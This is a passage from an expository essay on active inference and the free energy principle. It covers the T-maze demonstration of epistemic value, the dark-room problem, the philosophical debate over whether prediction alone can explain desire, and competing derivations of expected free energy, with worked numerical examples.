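Torresan and colleagues call this an implicit epistemic drive, since it makes agents try unfamiliar plans and so learn what those plans do. Soft preferences reduce the effect. Another term in the agents' scores, which penalizes plans that leave the agent unsure what it will observe, also reduces it, but not enough to remove the problem. The agents reached the goal as often as they did because they chose each move by adding up the probabilities of all the plans that began with it, instead of following the best-scoring plan. The six good plans together usually had enough probability to determine the choice.

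### The maze with a cue

Friston and colleagues first demonstrated the value of information in 2015, using a T-shaped maze. The agent, a simulated rat, starts in the center. There is food at the end of either the left or the right arm, and the rat does not know which. The lower arm contains no food but has a cue showing where the food is. The rat can make only two moves, and it cannot leave the left or right arm once it has entered. The best strategy is therefore to look at the cue and then go to the arm it indicates.

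The version by van Oostrum and colleagues is simple enough to calculate by hand. The agent's preferences for reward, nothing and loss are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1. The correct arm gives a reward 98% of the time, and the wrong arm gives a loss 98% of the time. I assume each gives the opposite result the other 2% of the time. The table shows the scores of single moves, with the log preference for nothing set to zero.

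| Move | Pragmatic value | Epistemic value | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cue: stay in the center | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Before the cue: go to the cue | 0 | 0.693 | −0.693 |
| Before the cue: enter either arm | −0.144 | 0.595 | −0.451 |
| After the cue: stay there | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the cue: enter the indicated arm | 0.383 | 0 | −0.383 |
| After the cue: enter the other arm | −0.671 | 0 | 0.671 |

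At first, going to the cue scores best, entirely because of its epistemic value. Entering an arm would show the rat where the food is almost as reliably, but at the risk of a loss. Once the rat has seen the cue, it can learn nothing more from any move, so it follows its preferences and goes to the food.

Without the epistemic column, the rat has no reason to choose the cue over the center. Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility* by running three agents through the maze for 50 trials each, occasionally moving the food. The first minimized expected free energy and went to the cue and then to the food on every trial. The second valued only information. It went to the cue, then stayed there or wandered back to the center because it had nothing left to learn. The third valued only preferred outcomes and was as likely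 to wait in the center as to visit the cue. On the first trial it waited and then entered the wrong arm.

An agent without the epistemic term behaves differently in different versions of the maze. In *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (2021), a purely goal-directed agent is supposed to head straight for one of the arms, but in a simulation in *Sophisticated Inference* (2020), such an agent stayed out of both. This makes sense because when the two arms look equally good, the agent's choice depends on how heavily it weighs a loss and how it breaks ties.

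These comparisons are a little unfair to the agent that only wants food, because every plan in them is a fixed list of moves, such as "cue, then left". An agent limited to such lists can't consider the plan "go to the cue, then go wherever it points". In the table's terms, that plan has an expected pragmatic value of 0.383 and staying put has none, so an agent that could consider it would visit the cue without any curiosity. Decision theorists have long explained the value of information by saying that it improves later choices.

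Friston and colleagues acknowledge in their 2016 paper that one can solve such problems by treating the agent's own beliefs as part of the state it plans over. They call this solution elegant but point out that the calculations quickly become unmanageable. The maze therefore shows that epistemic value can substitute for planning through everything one might learn and takes less computation, but not that an agent needs curiosity to look for information. Unlike an agent that plans over its beliefs, an agent with an epistemic term would go and look at a cue even if the cue had nothing to do with food.

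*Sophisticated Inference* develops a recursive form of planning within active inference and tests it in the same maze. The sophisticated agent found the cue more attractive than a simpler agent did, but the simpler agent did better in this case because it stopped collecting information and started going straight to the food a few trials earlier.

Researchers still use the maze as a standard test. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) makes it harder by letting the agent move only between neighboring locations, so it must plan further ahead to reach the cue. In *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026), the agent moves continuously. One test places the cue away from any route to the food, so the agent has no other reason to go there. The agent's epistemic value is highest exactly at the cue. The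 comparison agent cannot register the cue's value and is drawn only toward the arm it already thought more likely to hold the food.

### When the rat stops checking

The agent in the 2021 simulation visited the cue on every trial, even when the food had been in the same place for many trials, because the researchers had removed its ability to learn from one trial to the next. The agent in the 2016 paper kept that ability. Over 32 trials, the food changed sides a couple of times at the start and then stayed on one side. For about the first 20 trials, the agent went to the cue and then to the food. After that it was confident enough to go straight to the food, and it did better because it spent both of its moves there instead of one.

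Real rats do something similar. When they are learning a maze, they often stop at a junction and look back and forth before choosing, which psychologists call vicarious trial and error. During these pauses, cells in the hippocampus that normally track the rat's position fire in sequence, as if the rat were running down one arm and then the other. The pauses become rarer as the rat learns the maze, and they can return when the experimenter changes it.

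Pezzulo and colleagues modeled such a pause as an action that collects information from memory instead of from the world. Remembering carried a small penalty, and the simulated rat assigned a 10% probability to the food moving after each trial. The rat consulted its memory early on and stopped once it was familiar with the maze. Real rats behave similarly, but other theories in which thinking takes time and becomes less useful with experience would also predict this. Pezzulo and colleagues therefore propose testing a further prediction, that pauses should be common when a wrong choice has serious consequences and rare when there is plenty of reward and little point in exploring.

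### Back to the dark room

Suppose the agent in the dark room can either stay in the dark or switch on a lamp and look around. There is food on the left or the right, and the agent thinks the two are equally likely. Its preference distribution gives darkness a probability of 0.4, seeing food on the left 0.3, and seeing food on the right 0.3.

If the agent stays in the dark, it learns nothing, so its score is just −ln 0.4, or 0.916. If it looks, it sees food on one side or the other, and either sight has a surprise of −ln 0.3, or 1.204, under its preferences. It also learns where the food is, which is worth 0.693 nats. Looking therefore scores 1.204 − 0.693, or 0.511, which is lower, so the agent leaves the dark.

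The other way of splitting the score, into risk and ambiguity, gives the same result. Ambiguity is zero in both cases, because an agent that knew where the food was would also know what it would see. The risk of staying is ln(1/0.4), or 0.916, and the risk of looking is ln(0.5/0.3), or 0.511.

The agent now knows where the food is, so looking again would give it no new information, and the score for looking rises to 1.204. Staying in the dark still has the lower score, 0.916, so the agent switches off the lamp.

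An agent that draws its plans at random would be less decisive. At a precision of 1, it would look 60% of the time at first and 43% of the time once it knew where the food was. An agent with high precision would almost always look once and then go back to the dark. Looking stops being worthwhile once the agent is about 92% sure which side the food is on.

If the food can move, the agent's knowledge goes out of date. Suppose the food has a 5% chance of changing sides after each step. One step after looking, the agent is still sure enough to stay in the dark. After two steps, it is only 90.5% sure, so it looks again. An agent in a changing world would keep coming out to check and going back into the dark in between.

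How the designer defines the agent's preferences matters more than this. Suppose the designer had given "food seen" a single probability of 0.6 instead of separate probabilities for seeing food on the left and on the right. Looking would still score −ln 0.6 = 0.511, but the score would not rise once the agent knew where the food was, so the agent would leave the lamp on permanently. The total preference for seeing food is 0.6 in both cases, and the only difference is whether the designer counted it as one observation or two.

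Curiosity therefore moves the agent only while there is something to learn. If the food never moves, one look is enough, and after that only the agent's preferences can keep it in the light.

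## The dispute over motivation, 2016 to 2020

The agent with the lamp went back into the dark once it knew where the food was, because its preferences gave it too little reason to stay in the light. From 2016 onward, philosophers and psychologists argued about whether a theory built on prediction can account for preferences, or whether its supporters have to take the concept from the ordinary psychology they hoped to replace.

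Ordinary psychology explains an action by a belief and a desire, a division that philosophers trace to David Hume. A person should change a belief that doesn't fit the world, but a desire gives her a reason to change the world. She drinks water because she wants to quench her thirst and believes that water will do so. Many supporters of predictive processing wanted to explain such actions with predictions alone. In *Hierarchical Active Inference*, Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2018) hold that prior beliefs encode the value of an outcome, so the brain needs no separate representation of value.

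### Forecasting hunger and wanting food

Colin Klein, a philosopher at the Australian National University, argued in *What do predictive coders want?* that the dark room showed predictions were not enough to explain motivation. The paper appeared online in October 2016 and in a journal issue in 2018.

He was attacking the popular answer that hunger and thirst would surprise someone in a dark room enough to make her leave. *Is prediction error minimization all there is to the mind*, a post on the philosophy site Brains, adds loneliness to hunger and thirst and stresses that the brain reduces prediction error on average and in the long run.

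Klein replied that a person in a dark room could predict her hunger perfectly. The psychologists Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone quote his forecast in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020): "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". If she predicts every hunger pang, the pangs produce no prediction error, and nothing drives her to leave.

Suppose, using invented figures, that after ten hours in the room she forecasts hunger with a probability of 0.95. The surprise of hunger is then only 0.05 nats. If her body also has a fixed expectation that gives hunger a probability of 0.02, the surprise under that expectation is 3.9 nats. The popular answer depends on the larger number. Klein asks why the fixed expectation should govern what she does when she also has an accurate forecast.

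The challenge is much harder for some forms of the theory than for others. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, distinguish two forms that participants in the 2020 debate tended to mix up. In "optimistic" predictive processing, an agent has only predictions, and it acts to make the ones that are favorable and hard to revise come true. In "preference" predictive processing, which they date to Friston's 2015 work on epistemic value, the agent scores its plans by expected free energy and keeps its preference distribution separate from its model of the world.

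Klein's hunger argument is a serious problem for the optimistic version, where the forecast and the fixed expectation are the same kind of state and make rival predictions about the same event. The preference version easily avoids this problem, because an agent can forecast hunger at 0.95, give it a preference of 0.02, and leave to find food. In this version, however, the preference plays exactly the role of a desire.

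### Klein's three-way verdict

Klein concluded that every way of solving the problem with predictive coding alone is either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable. The free energy principle might avoid this dilemma, but only as a highly idealized model that is literally false of real creatures.

It is difficult to write down a prediction that would make somebody drink. "I drink water when I'm thirsty" is short enough for a brain to store, but it is false of people who are fasting or know the water is contaminated. A more accurate prediction needs a list of exceptions. The agent also has to choose between actions, and Junker and colleagues explain that without a value for each action, it must compare long series of predictions about what it would do under various conditions. Twenty yes-or-no conditions have more than a million combinations.

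A well-built model would group the contaminated water with the fast day instead of listing each case separately. But these cases are alike in that drinking is a worse idea than usual, and an agent that tracks this similarity is tracking value.

The idealization charge concerns the free energy principle's starting point, that a living thing must occupy the states that let it go on existing. Klein denies that existing and being well adapted are the same. A change in the environment can make an animal sterile without killing it, but natural selection works on animals that reproduce, and he finds very little about reproduction in the principle. More hopefully, he concludes that real creatures may have many sorts of motivational states, some of which depend on the body and its surroundings, and that all of these could be consistent with the principle. Supporters could accept this if they gave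 up trying to explain everything with prediction.

In 2020 Klein added an argument about speed in a short unpublished letter, *Predictive Processing*. In standard predictive coding, lower areas of the brain send upward only the error in a prediction. Suppose someone comes home to find an elephant in the living room. If the error signal is a single bit, meaning "wrong", the higher areas have to keep guessing. If it is a complete list of the differences between the guess and the scene, it takes as much capacity as a description of the elephant, so the brain could have sent that instead. A signal between these extremes saves capacity but takes more rounds of guessing, which is dangerous when a predator is approaching.

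Klein grants that the trade is sometimes worth making, for instance in controlling movements or learning from rewards. His argument applies to both versions if they are theories of how brain cells communicate. It does not apply to a computer program that scores plans by expected free energy, because such a program need not pass errors between levels.

### Why act when you could revise?

Sun and Firestone recast the objection as a puzzle about the link between prediction and action. Andy Clark had described the desire for a glass of water as a prediction that one is drinking it now. That prediction is false, and drinking removes the error. Predicting that one is not drinking also removes it, and is usually easier.

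Sun and Firestone question a possible reply from supporters, that evidence cannot change certain predictions. "I won't die of thirst" is too vague to guide anyone to a tap, while "I drink water when I'm thirsty" is specific enough but plainly open to revision. A hunger striker, for example, gives up food and drink, and she seems to do it by changing what she predicts about her own behavior. Nobody is born knowing about hunger strikes or religious fasts, so these exceptions cannot be innate. Theorists who keep adding exceptions end up describing what people do instead of explaining it.

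Klein (2021), in *A Humean challenge to predictive coding*, developed the same difficulty into a dilemma, which Junker and colleagues describe. The predictions that drive action must resist evidence, or the agent would revise them instead of acting. But an agent that learns its water is contaminated needs to stop acting on "I drink when I'm thirsty". If ordinary evidence could change that prediction, a long spell of thirst without water would also weaken it, so the thirstier the agent became, the less it would expect to drink. An agent whose desires are separate from its beliefs avoids this problem because it can come to prefer bottled water without changing its beliefs about its surroundings.

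I think this is the best argument against the optimistic version, because it doesn't depend on a dark room and applies to ordinary learning about what is worth doing.

### The comparison with Skinner

Friston's answer to the dark-room problem was that people do not expect to be in dark rooms. Sun and Firestone accept that an agent that predicts it will not linger in dark rooms can reduce its prediction error by leaving. But they worry that this answer works too well, and compare it to an episode in the history of psychology.

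The behaviorist B. F. Skinner tried to explain all behavior by reinforcement, the process in which rewarding consequences make an action more frequent. In a 1959 review, the linguist Noam Chomsky listed things people do without any obvious reward, such as talking to themselves, playing music in private or imitating the sound of a car. Skinner held that people reinforce themselves in such cases. Chomsky answered that this was either false, because talking to oneself is not particularly rewarding, or true only because "reinforcing" had come to cover whatever a person does.

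Sun and Firestone see the same choice facing the predictive theorist. Either people don't predict how long they will linger in rooms, or they do, and then any behavior can be explained by a matching prediction. Dancing could be explained by a prediction that one will not stay still, and giving to charity by a prediction that one will do good deeds. Clark had already conceded the underlying point in *A nice surprise?* (2017), citing a 1981 proof by Brown that any behavior is optimal under some set of prior probabilities.

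The comparison is fair to explanations invented after seeing what a person did, but less fair to a model whose preferences a researcher fixes beforehand. Economists face a similar risk of empty explanations with utility, and they reduce it by estimating a person's preferences from some choices and predicting others. Researchers in active inference can do the same with a preference distribution, but they would then be testing one model of one agent, and a successful test would not show that prediction explains everything people do.

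### Optimism and precision

Two replies appeared in the same journal in 2020. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argue that an agent's model must have an optimistic bias. During a famine, an animal's model may still give a high probability to adequate blood sugar, and the resulting prediction error keeps the animal looking for food. They cite William James's observation that people sometimes get evidence for a belief only after adopting it without evidence.

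Their answer to the act-or-revise puzzle depends on precision, which here means an agent's confidence in a prediction or a sensory signal. (In the formula for choosing plans, precision means how reliably an agent picks the best one.) Suppose a body predicts a temperature of 37 degrees and its sensors read 35. The agent's estimate is an average of the two, weighted by their precision. If the prediction has nine times the precision of the sensors, the estimate is 36.8 degrees. Revision has removed 0.2 degrees of the mismatch, and shivering must remove the other 1.8. If the prediction has only a ninth of the sensors' precision, the estimate is 35.2 degrees, and shivering must remove only 0.2.

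On this account, any prediction can be more like a goal or more like a belief. Van de Cruys and colleagues write that there is "no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". A child who sees herself as a math whiz has a goal. If she finds she is not very good at math and lowers her expectations, the goal becomes something like a belief. Precision can be innate, as with body temperature, or come from habit or other people. A hunger striker's social or ideological expectations temporarily have more precision than the signals from her stomach.

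This explains how an agent could act on one prediction and revise another, but the question of motivation then becomes why one prediction gets more precision than the other. The hunger striker's convictions presumably outweigh her hunger because she cares about her cause. Junker and colleagues point out that if a person adjusts her precision as she sees fit, the theory has put a second agent inside the first and still has to explain what the second agent wants. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that the generative model includes expectations about when to act and when to revise. That may be right, but they do not say what those expectations are for a creature in a dark room.

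Placebo experiments support the general idea by showing that precision matters in the body. Confident expectations of relief reduce pain, even in the responses of the spinal cord, and the effect varies with how confident the experimenters make their subjects. However, a placebo changes how a person feels without changing anything around her, so it resembles revising an estimate more than getting up to fetch a glass of water.

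### Does the agent have to be wrong about the world?

In the temperature example, the body that shivers hardest does so because it wrongly estimates that it is at 36.8 degrees when its sensors read 35. Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, do not find this kind of error strange. Using a simulated agent, they argue that the paradox arises mainly because people assume that agents should have accurate models of the world. They consider this assumption a legacy of cognitivism, the view that thinking is computation over internal representations. If the purpose of a model is to control behavior, it can include false assumptions that make the agent do useful things. The temperature-seeking agent that Buckley and colleagues built in 2017 worked this way, because it falsely believed that its surroundings would drift to 4 degrees.

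Baltieri and Buckley's diagnosis is a good reply to the view that a prediction machine must aim for accurate beliefs. But it doesn't specify which false assumptions an agent should have, so researchers still have to choose them or explain how they evolved.

Wiese (2017), in *Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations*, argued that even a simple movement requires the brain to misrepresent the state of the body. In active inference, the brain sends the muscles a prediction of what the body would feel if the movement had already happened, and reflexes move the body to match it. To raise an arm, the brain must briefly predict the sensations of a raised arm and give little weight to the evidence that the arm is still hanging down.

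Yon, Heyes and Press, in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020), think the single-state theory fails here. Precision is zero-sum, so giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the evidence that could correct it. A single state cannot represent both that the agent's hand is by its side and that it should be holding a mug. Yet people monitor their movements as they make them. If something unexpectedly pushes a person's hand off course while she is reaching for an object, she corrects the movement on the way.

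Yon and colleagues add evidence from psychiatry. People with drug addictions can expect a drug to give them no pleasure and still feel a strong compulsion to take it. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel urges to do things that they believe will have no effect. These cases are hard to describe unless beliefs and desires are separate. Yon and colleagues don't deny that the brain reduces errors, and they accept that some of its levels may not distinguish beliefs from desires, but they argue that this can't be true of every level.

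### Curiosity and the Homeostatic Room

The other reply, *Curious Inferences* (2020) by Seth, Millidge and colleagues, appeals to expected free energy. To keep future surprise low, an agent has to learn about its surroundings now, so it will leave the room even if this increases its prediction error for a while. If the curiosity term in expected free energy does follow from the free energy principle, the agent has a reason to leave that does not depend on any prediction about dark rooms.

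In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone answered both groups by imagining a dark room that has an intravenous drip with the right electrolytes, a thermostat, and whatever else a body needs. This "Homeostatic Room" should be ideal for an agent whose only fixed expectations concern its body, but a person would probably not stay.

Minimizing expected free energy doesn't get the agent out of the dark room. The score equals risk plus ambiguity, and neither can be negative, so no plan can score below zero. Suppose the agent's preference distribution gives a probability of 0.99 to being warm, fed and hydrated, and the room guarantees all three. Staying has a risk of −ln 0.99, or 0.010 nats, and no ambiguity. Going out could lower the score by at most 0.010 nats, however much there is to discover. The agent can learn more only if it expects more varied observations,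 and given its preferences, these raise its risk. In some models the score also includes a bonus for learning the probabilities in the agent's model, which can take it below zero, but the bonus shrinks as the agent learns.

The Homeostatic Room is therefore a problem for both versions of the theory if the agent's preferences are only about the body. A supporter can add preferences for seeing friends or going on hikes, and the agent will leave. Sun and Firestone say that calling these predictions "optimistic" assumes desires without saying so, because what counts as optimistic depends on what someone wants. An optimistic ascetic predicts a day of solitary meditation, whereas someone else predicts a feast. Evolution can't define optimism either, since an ascetic's hopes are not the ones that would maximize her offspring.

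Supporters of the preference version can accept the charge, since they already let the designer write any preferences into the model. In 2019 Sajid and colleagues had called the contrast with reinforcement learning "in one sense" a false one. The charge is a problem only for supporters who claim to have done without desires.

### How long is the long run?

Seth and colleagues write of "long temporal horizons", and Sun and Firestone ask whether this means a day, a lifetime or the history of the species. A theorist who can choose the period after seeing the behavior can make almost any behavior fit. In a simulation, the programmer fixes the period by deciding how many moves ahead the agent plans, which was two for the simulated rat in the maze. Nobody has proposed a figure for human beings, so the objection applies only to the long-run explanation of human behavior.

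Some behavior doesn't improve prediction over any period. People replay a favorite song or reread a poem they know by heart, and learn very little. A terminally ill patient may go on a trip she has always wanted to take, though she will not live long enough to use what she learns. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain poetry and rollercoasters in detail, but they regard such behavior as rare. Sun and Firestone reply that art, adventure and moral commitment are among the most important things in human lives.

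Clark had taken this problem more seriously than most supporters. His 2017 paper split the dark-room objection into three traps. One of them, the "Death Trap," is that an agent might sit in a corner until it starves. His answer starts with signals from inside the body. As blood sugar falls, the precision of signals connected with food rises, and the animal's behavior changes. Saying that an animal "expects to find food" is then shorthand for a large web of predictions and precisions.

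The "Boredom Trap" is that an agent might stay alive but seek out only what it already expects. Clark considers the "Merely Modest Exploration Trap" the most damaging. Even if exploring reduces uncertainty in the long run, this would justify only moderate, practical curiosity, whereas people value novelty far beyond its practical use. Clark argues that minimizing long-term prediction error is not enough by itself, and that a solution must also include what evolution has built into each species, the search for information, and cultural practices.

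The solution is sensible, but accepting it means conceding much of what the critics wanted. Van de Cruys and colleagues come closer to a mechanism by proposing that people like to reduce their errors faster than they expected to. This could explain why people enjoy a puzzle or a new game, where they improve quickly, but it doesn't obviously explain why they enjoy a song they have heard hundreds of times.

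### Predictions one hopes are false

If predictions lead people to fulfill them, unwelcome predictions should do so too. Sun and Firestone imagine someone who predicts that she will drink too much on a night out. To prevent it, she takes less cash and asks her friends to watch her. On the optimistic version, her prediction ought to make her drink more, and her friends, who now predict it too, ought to encourage her. People who expect a stock-market crash also don't try to cause one.

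Van de Cruys and colleagues hold that action comes from precise predictions about the body's own movements. An investor's forecast of a crash involves no such prediction, so on their account it would not produce action. The drinker is a harder case because drinking is a bodily movement that she confidently predicts. Sun and Firestone consider whether she might be mistaken about what she predicts, or might be predicting that she will either overdrink or prevent it. They find the first idea implausible and the second too loosely constrained.

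The preference version easily explains this case. Suppose the drinker assigns overdrinking a preferred probability of 0.05, and expects to overdrink with probability 0.8 if she takes a full wallet and 0.2 if she takes a little cash. The risk is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.05) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.95), or 1.91 nats, for the full wallet and 0.14 nats for the cash. She takes the cash because she expects to overdrink with a full wallet and prefers not to.

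### A framework or a hypothesis

Seth and colleagues also answered the charge of triviality. They call the free energy principle a framework, not a hypothesis, and judge it by the testable hypotheses it generates. For example, models of expected free energy make specific predictions about eye movements. Different formulas for expected free energy also predict different behavior, so researchers can choose between them by experiment.

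Sun and Firestone find this "a little too clever". Reinforcement is not a falsifiable hypothesis either, they say, but it was possible to refute the claim that reinforcement explains all human behavior, and the same is true of the claim that one framework explains everything about the mind. They complain that neither reply states what evidence should reduce our confidence in that claim. Van de Cruys and colleagues do offer a general recipe, which is to specify an organism's body, environment and initial expectations, then show that everything else follows from minimizing long-term prediction error. This would be a demanding test if someone carried it out for a whole animal. The tests that Seth and colleagues describe would identify the best formula within the framework, but the framework would survive any result.

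### Beliefs and desires after 2020

Clark went furthest in defending the single-state view, arguing in *Beyond desire?* (2020) that desires emerge from webs of prior "beliefs" and that the worry about motivation is misplaced. Later writers mostly looked for something in the mathematics that could serve as a desire. In *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* (2022), Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer separate models of movement from models of decision-making and locate desires in the decision models.

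Junker and colleagues point out that the usual models store what the agent knows about its surroundings in two tables of probabilities, called A and B, and its preferences in a third, called C. Learning changes A and B but normally leaves C alone, so an agent can learn that it lives in a blue world and still prefer red.

The 2022 textbook *Active Inference* describes a preference as a belief about what the agent will do and encounter. Junker and colleagues answer that "belief" in this literature means any probability distribution, and that a state's function determines whether it is a belief or a desire. This seems right, because a distribution that the agent uses to rank its plans, and does not revise when evidence contradicts it, works like a desire even if it is called a belief.

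Friston has since co-authored a paper that takes this view. In *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?* (2026), Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues present an agent's estimates of hidden states as its beliefs and its prior preferences as its desires. They write that active inference "explicitly preserves" the classical structure of belief and desire. This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 statement that there is no essential difference.

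Other writers still defend a more unified account. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, start from the idea that the brain gives some predictions priority over others. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, considers the division between belief and desire unnecessary. He treats desire as an inference about how one's feelings are changing, which sets the precision of possible plans. On his account, a bacterium swims toward food without desiring it, because desire requires the ability to hold back an action, as honeybees do when they watch a scout's dance to the end before flying off to forage. Krupnik accepts that people with depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder must then in some sense desire their condition, which many of them would dispute.

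Separating preferences from beliefs leaves open the question of how an agent learns what to prefer. In 2021 Sajid and others simulated agents that learned preferences the same way as beliefs, by counting what they observed. Agents that ran into obstacles more often than they reached the goal learned to seek out obstacles. Junker and colleagues illustrate this kind of learning with a visitor to an Italian village who orders at random from the only restaurant's menu. By chance he eats spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, concludes that he is the sort of person who likes spaghetti, and orders it for the rest of his life without ever asking whether it tastes good.

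An agent that learns its preferences by Bayes' rule has the problem Klein identified, because what it likes drifts toward what it expects. An agent in a dark room would come to like the dark. Junker and colleagues suggest using a different way of learning values, borrowed from reinforcement learning or decision theory. They see no obstacle to this except the wish for a theory of the mind that uses only prior beliefs and Bayesian updating.

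## Whether curiosity follows from the principle, 2020 to 2026

In 2020 Seth and colleagues answered the dark-room problem by arguing that expected free energy includes a reward for gaining information. Their answer depends on the claim that this reward follows mathematically from the free energy principle. Supporters of active inference argued that an agent that minimizes free energy must also minimize the free energy it expects in the future, and that the formula for this expected free energy contains the reward. They saw this as an advantage over reinforcement learning, where engineers add a bonus for exploration.

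Beren Millidge, a co-author of that answer, argued in detail against this claim the same year. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, he and his colleagues extended free energy to the future in the most direct way they could find, and the result no longer included a reward for gaining information.

### The free energy of the future

The usual argument for expected free energy is that everything about an organism, including whatever determines its plans, must change to minimize free energy. An agent that did not expect its plans to minimize free energy would pick plans that fail to do so, and so would not be a free-energy minimizer. Millidge and colleagues point out that this argument requires a definition of the free energy of future observations, which supporters had assumed was expected free energy.

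Ordinary free energy measures how far the agent's belief after an observation lies from its model, and it is never lower than surprise. Millidge and colleagues require both properties of any extension to the future. They apply the ordinary formula to a future step under a plan π, and average over the observations the agent predicts:

free energy of the future = Σ Q(o, s | π) · [ln Q(s | o, π) − ln P̃(o, s)]

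P̃(o, s) is the agent's model of the future, biased toward its preferences. It equals C(o) · Q(s | o, π), the preferred probability of an observation times what the agent would believe after making it. In the same notation,

expected free energy = Σ Q(o, s | π) · [ln Q(s | π) − ln P̃(o, s)]

The free energy of the future starts from the belief the agent would hold after the observation, as ordinary free energy does. Expected free energy starts from the belief it holds beforehand. The average difference between the logarithms of these two beliefs is the expected information gain, so

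expected free energy = free energy of the future − expected information gain

Millidge and colleagues conclude that expected free energy includes a reward for information "by construction". Removing that reward cancels the beliefs in the formula and leaves only the surprise that the agent expects under its preferences.

In the lamp-and-food example, staying in the dark scores 0.916 under both expected free energy and the free energy of the future, because the agent learns nothing there. Looking scores 0.511 under expected free energy, so an agent that minimizes expected free energy looks. The free energy of the future adds back the 0.693 nats of information, which raises the score for looking to 1.204, so an agent that minimizes it stays in the dark.

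Expected free energy also fails to limit surprise. The agent expects 1.204 nats of surprise from looking, but the score is only 0.511. An agent can lower such a score by choosing more informative observations even if its surprise does not fall. (If the agent's beliefs after an observation are so inaccurate that the error exceeds the information gain, expected free energy rises above surprise again.)

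Millidge and colleagues add that the free energy of the future discourages exploration, because information gain appears as a penalty when the formula is rearranged. That claim is a little too strong for an agent with preferences, since another term in the rearranged formula offsets the penalty. In the lamp example, the agent is indifferent to information and would give looking a score of 1.204 whether or not it already knew where the food was.

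An agent without preferences, whose model contains only its predictions, avoids information. Its free energy of the future is the entropy of the observations it predicts, which is 0 in the dark and 0.693 with the lamp on. It is essentially the agent Thornton described in 2012, which blocks out its senses.

### Matching a desired future

Millidge and colleagues wanted to keep the curiosity, so they proposed another objective, the free energy of the expected future:

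free energy of the expected future = Σ Q(o, s | π) · [ln Q(o, s | π) − ln P̃(o, s)]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the future the agent predicts from the future it desires. It contains the same reward for information as expected free energy.

The proposal assumes that the agent aims to make the two futures match. It also needs two models, an accurate one to predict what will happen and a copy biased toward what the agent wants. In its favor, the objective becomes ordinary free energy once an observation has arrived, if one also assumes that an agent cannot usefully want the present to be different. The agent could then use one objective for both perception and planning. Millidge and colleagues suggest that one could therefore argue that the free energy principle requires this objective, but they leave open which objective it requires, if any.

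Friston's 2012 division of average surprise into entropy and divergence helps to explain the agent's curiosity. For the plan of looking, the entropy is 0.693 nats and the divergence is 0.511 nats. The free energy of the future includes both, while the free energy of the expected future includes only the divergence, so an agent that minimizes the latter looks. The agent is curious because its objective does not penalize a plan for the agent's own uncertainty, as it would have to if the agent's only aim were low surprise.

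Ignoring this uncertainty has a drawback. Suppose the room also has a screen that shows food on the left or the right at random, regardless of where the real food is. The agent's preferences are the same as before.

| Objective (lower is better) | Stay in the dark | Switch on the lamp | Watch the random screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy of the future | 0.916 | 1.204 | 1.204 |
| Expected free energy | 0.916 | 0.511 | 1.204 |
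| Free energy of the expected future | 0.916 | 0.511 | 0.511 |

An agent that minimizes the free energy of the expected future would rather watch a screen whose pictures it can never learn to predict than sit in the dark, provided the pictures match its preferences reasonably well. It would never tire of watching. Millidge and colleagues acknowledge that their objective draws an agent toward states where it is unsure what it will observe. Expected free energy avoids this by penalizing ambiguity.

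### When an agent prefers what it predicts

In the work described so far, designers chose the preferences of every agent that had any. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (Pazem, Krumm and colleagues, 2024) let an agent derive its preferences from its own predictions, and the dark-room problem reappeared.

The agent stores what it has learned in a human-readable graph instead of a neural network. It receives no external reward, and strengthens the connections that led to correct predictions. In the first stage of training it has no task, so the researchers looked for preferences that would help it improve its model. They set its preferences equal to its own predictions, averaged over the actions it might take.

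The expected free energy of an action is then the divergence of its predicted result from the average prediction. An agent that minimizes this divergence takes the action that changes its expectations least. Pazem and colleagues recognize this as the dark-room problem, since such an agent would stay where it expects the least surprise.

In an invented example, an agent stays in its room 80% of the time and otherwise goes to one of four places, each equally likely. Staying scores ln(1/0.8), or 0.223, and going out scores ln(0.25/0.05), or 1.609, where lower is better. The more often the agent stays, the better staying scores. An agent that usually went out would be just as reluctant to come home, so in this example habit keeps the agent in its room.

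Pazem and colleagues solved the problem by making the agent favor the actions with the highest expected free energy, instead of the lowest, during what they call the "wandering phase". Afterwards they give it a target observation to prefer.

They tested the method on a task that required well-timed responses and on a grid where different places could look the same. The agents learned to tell apart situations that produced identical observations, and could then work out how to reach any target. But while they wandered, the agents sought out high expected free energy. This behavior does not follow from the instruction to minimize free energy, although the researchers had a good practical reason for it.

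### Derivations from physics

Some supporters have tried to derive expected free energy from more basic assumptions. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) presents it as a "fairly universal" objective for selecting a system's most likely paths of action. The most ambitious derivation is by Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*. They treat an agent and its environment as one random process and derive an equation for the probability of a course of action *a*, given the agent's history *h*:

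−ln P(a | h) = Σ P(s, o | a, h) · [ln P(s | a, h) − ln P(s, o | h)]

Here *s* is the course of events outside the agent and *o* is what it observes. The right-hand side has the form of expected free energy, with P(s, o | h) in place of the preferences. The main assumption is that the agent is "precise", meaning that a detailed enough description of outside events determines everything it observes and does. Da Costa and colleagues argue that this holds for people because, unlike small particles, they are large enough to obey classical mechanics.

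The equation follows from these assumptions, but it does not show that the agent is curious. P(s, o | h) is the probability of what will happen given the agent's history, averaged over the actions it might take. If this is called a preference, the agent prefers whatever is likely to happen to it, which is how Pazem and colleagues reintroduced the dark-room problem. If an agent always stays in the dark, its probability of staying is 1, so its score is −ln 1 = 0, the best possible.

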